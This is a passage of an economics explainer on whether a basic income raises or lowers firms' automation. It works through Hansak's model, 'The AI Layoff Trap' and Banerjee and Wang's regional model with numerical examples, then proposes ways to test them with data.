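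The result depends heavily on how strongly people respond to taxes. With a Frisch elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.7, firms automate more than before for most payment sizes. Cesarini and colleagues' estimate for Sweden, 0.15, is much closer to the lower value.

Small payments also increase automation. A payment below 30% of the median income is worth less than the benefits it replaces, so people search harder for work and accept lower wages. This leads firms to expand and buy more robots. Where the median worker earns $50,000, a payment of $12,000 falls in this range.

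After the reform, investment in robots first rises to about 8% above its old level and later falls below it. The adjustment takes almost two generations.

Older workers in the non-college sector gain most from the reform, by up to 21% of lifetime consumption at around age 65. The least productive workers gain up to 33%. Graduates of every age lose, but there are fewer of them, so 56% of workers would vote for the reform. People who start work after it lose in both sectors, and the average newborn in the long run loses 14%. These figures come from the January 2023 version of Hansak's paper, which was also part of the German Economic Association's 2025 annual conference, so later figures may differ.

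### What saving would change

Workers in Hansak's model spend everything they earn, and this assumption could bias the effect on automation either way. Without savings, a degree is one of the few ways to protect oneself against losing a job to a robot, so a basic income, which also offers protection, greatly reduces college attendance. If workers could save, they would depend less on a degree for security, so college attendance would probably respond less to the payment, and the price of robot-made goods would fall less.

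However, Hansak's model also fixes the interest rate. In Daruich and Fernández's model, households save less when they receive a basic income, and the interest rate rises. If the annual interest rate rose by one percentage point, a robot's value would fall by about 5%, and firms would buy 5% fewer robots before other prices adjusted. This effect is large compared with the 1.7% fall in robots' share of jobs in Hansak's results.

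The assumption also exaggerates the value of the payment as insurance, because nobody has anything else to fall back on. Newborns lose 14% even with this exaggeration, which suggests that letting them save would not make them prefer the reform.

Hansak also searches for the policy that newborns would prefer. It pays unemployed people only 15% of the median income, taxes consumption at 30% and subsidises profits. Under this policy, robots do 74.5% of jobs in the non-college sector, and newborns gain 19%. More automation helps them partly because firms in this model can always sell what they produce.

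### Layoffs and lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* starts from the possibility that layoffs leave firms with fewer customers. Its model has N identical firms whose workers buy the industry's goods. A firm that replaces a worker saves the wage, but most of the spending the worker cuts would have gone to other firms.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same task for $30, so the saving s is $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods (λ = 0.5), and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay from new jobs or benefits (η = 0.3). Each lost job then reduces the industry's sales by

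ℓ = λ·(1 − η)·w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 a day.

With seven firms, the one that automates loses $5 of this and its rivals lose $30. Each further task is also harder to hand over to AI. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs k·α, where k is $100. The firm stops when the saving no longer covers the extra cost and its own lost sales:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k = (70 − 5) / 100 = 65%.

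If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop automating at 35%. The excess automation when they decide separately is ℓ·(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms, N.

| Number of firms | Sales that a firm loses per job it cuts | Share of tasks automated | Excess automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | 0 points |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | 17.5 points |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | 30 points |
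| Very many | Almost $0 | 70% | 35 points |

The firms lose from this too. If each has 100 tasks, its daily profit is about $160 higher than with no automation when they all automate 65% of tasks, but would be about $610 higher if they all automated 35%. A firm that knows this still wouldn't gain by holding back alone, because it would give up its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs.

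### Why the payment drops out of the decision

The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* treats a basic income as money from general government revenue. People with and without jobs receive the same amount, so it adds a constant U to the industry's sales. A firm's profit is

profit = (A + U)/N + (λ − 1)·w·L + L·(s·α − ℓ·ᾱ − k·α²/2),

where A is spending from other sources, L is the firm's number of tasks, α is the share it automates and ᾱ is the average share across all firms. U/N doesn't depend on α, so it has no effect on the choice between automating one more task and keeping the worker. If U is $14,000 a day, each of the seven firms sells $2,000 more whether it automates 65 tasks or 64.

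A payment only to people who lose their jobs would work differently because it replaces some of the spending that layoffs remove. If wage insurance raised η from 30% to 65%, ℓ would halve to $17.50 and excess automation would halve to 15 points.

A tax on each automated task can remove the excess automation if it equals the loss that automating the task imposes on the firm's rivals, ℓ·(1 − 1/N), or $30 in the example. Firms then automate (70 − 30 − 5)/100 = 35% of their tasks. The paper calls a basic income a complement to this tax, because the payment supports people who have lost their jobs while the tax reduces the number of jobs lost. The tax could not pay for much of a basic income, though, since it would raise only $1,050 a day from each firm, or $10.50 for each of its original 100 workers.

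The tax rate doesn't have to be exact. A $15 tax would halve the excess and recover three-quarters of the lost profit. But the government would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, and if only one country introduced the tax, the work might move abroad. If displaced workers eventually found better-paid jobs, so that η rose above 1, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation instead.

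### How secure the neutral result is

A basic income leaves firms' automation decisions unchanged only under certain assumptions about who pays for it and how wages respond. Suppose a 20% tax on workers' income pays for it. A worker who loses a job then loses less after-tax income, so ℓ falls from $35 to $28. If the payment stays the same and the owners of firms cover the missing revenue, excess automation shrinks from 30 points to 24. If the government cuts the payment instead, workers as a group lose as much as before, so ℓ returns to $35.

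The wage matters more. If a basic income let workers demand 5% higher wages, as in the call centre example, the saving from AI would rise to $75 and firms would automate almost 70% of their tasks instead of 65%. In the paper's model, automation can lower wages but a basic income can't raise them.

A basic income also raises profits, which could attract new firms and increase automation, because each firm in a more crowded industry bears less of the harm from its own layoffs. This effect is small in the example. If the number of firms rose from seven to ten, the automated share would rise from 65% to 66.5%, and it could not exceed 70% however many firms entered.

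A basic income also changes how much firms automate when AI produces more than the people it replaces. *The AI Layoff Trap* doesn't discuss basic income in this case, but its equations imply that the payment increases automation. A firm with more productive machines wins a larger share of the industry's sales, and a basic income makes that share worth more. If AI produces 20% more per task than a person and sales are $100 a day per task, firms automate about 80% of tasks. A basic income that adds $20 a day to sales per task raises this to between 82% and 83%.

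The estimate of the total loss is also less certain than that of excess automation. In the basic version of the model, each firm produces the same quantity whether people or AI do the work, so lost spending lowers prices and customers get the same goods for less money. The estimate includes the firms' lost sales but not the customers' gain. Firms that agreed to automate less would keep prices up, much as a cartel does.

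### When automation spreads by itself

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model local service firms, such as law offices, whose best choice does depend on their rivals. All the firms already use AI, and each can either keep a full team or let AI take over much of the team's work and pay the AI supplier for each job. A full team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but clients pay more for its better work, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales.

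Suppose a firm with a full team pays 100 in salaries and an automated firm pays 40. Before salaries, the firm with a team keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales and the automated firm keeps 50 cents. Clients from outside the region spend 260 at each firm, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. The firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | If all other firms keep their teams | If all other firms automate |
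|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | 310 | 280 |
| Profit with a team | 117 | 96 |
| Profit when automated | 115 | 100 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so it can last either for all firms to automate or for all to keep teams. Each firm earns 100 when all automate and would earn 117 if all had teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn only 96. Expectations can therefore decide the outcome. If firms expect local spending to shrink, they automate, and the resulting layoffs reduce that spending.

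Banerjee and Wang don't study a basic income, but their equations imply that one can affect how much firms automate. An extra dollar of sales is worth 70 cents to a firm with a team and 50 cents to an automated one, so higher spending favours teams. If the national government paid the region's residents 50 for each firm, sales in the automated economy would rise from 280 to 305. A firm with a team would then earn 113.5 and an automated one 112.5, so firms would start to rebuild their teams. Once all had done so, the payments could stop, because keeping a team would again be the best choice.

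A basic income raises spending in a region only if the money comes from outside it, or from owners who spend their profits elsewhere. If the region's residents paid for their own basic income, local spending wouldn't change. A national programme could cause automation in richer regions that paid in more than they received. In the example, a region that started with teams and lost 50 per firm would see sales fall from 310 to 285, and its firms would earn more by automating.

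Higher wages could also cancel the benefit. In Banerjee and Wang's model, extra income doesn't make people less willing to work. If it did, and the payment of 50 raised wages by 5%, an automated firm would earn 111 and one that rebuilt its team would earn 109, so the region would stay automated.

Banerjee and Wang instead propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. California has a similar scheme for cars: manufacturers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments between firms that Banerjee and Wang propose need no public money and end once all firms have teams again. If too few teams are left, though, rebuilding them costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

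The two models also treat ownership differently. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, excess automation shrinks if owners spend more of their profits in the industry. In Banerjee and Wang's model, local ownership doesn't remove the trap, because payments to the AI supplier leave the region whoever owns the firms. The trap should therefore be stronger in countries that import their AI than in the United States, where many of those payments stay in the country.

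### Data that could separate the models

Cheaper production normally raises profits, so *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests looking for industries where profits fall as firms lay off large numbers of people. Customer support, software services and banks' back offices are good candidates. The effect should be strongest in industries with many small firms, but layoffs are not yet large enough for it to show up clearly.

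Falling profits would fit both Banerjee and Wang's model and *The AI Layoff Trap*, but the two models make different predictions about a loss of customers unrelated to AI. If a car factory closes, nearby law offices and accountants lose clients. In Banerjee and Wang's model, this makes them more likely to automate. In the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, it doesn't affect how much they automate, and if AI produces more than people do, the firms automate less. Researchers could compare what service firms spend on AI and on staff in towns that lost a large employer and in similar towns that didn't.

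Hansak's model depends on wages, job search and college attendance. The OpenResearch and Finnish experiments provide little evidence of a large effect through wages or job search, but too few people in each local labour market received the payments to give employers a reason to change wages or buy machines.

A better experiment would pay everyone in some randomly chosen towns and nobody in others, as GiveDirectly did with Kenyan villages. It would survey employers as well as recipients, and could record how long vacancies stay open, what new workers earn and how much firms spend on software. To test the part of Hansak's model that matters most for automation, it would also have to tax high earners and last long enough for teenagers to decide whether a degree was still worth getting.
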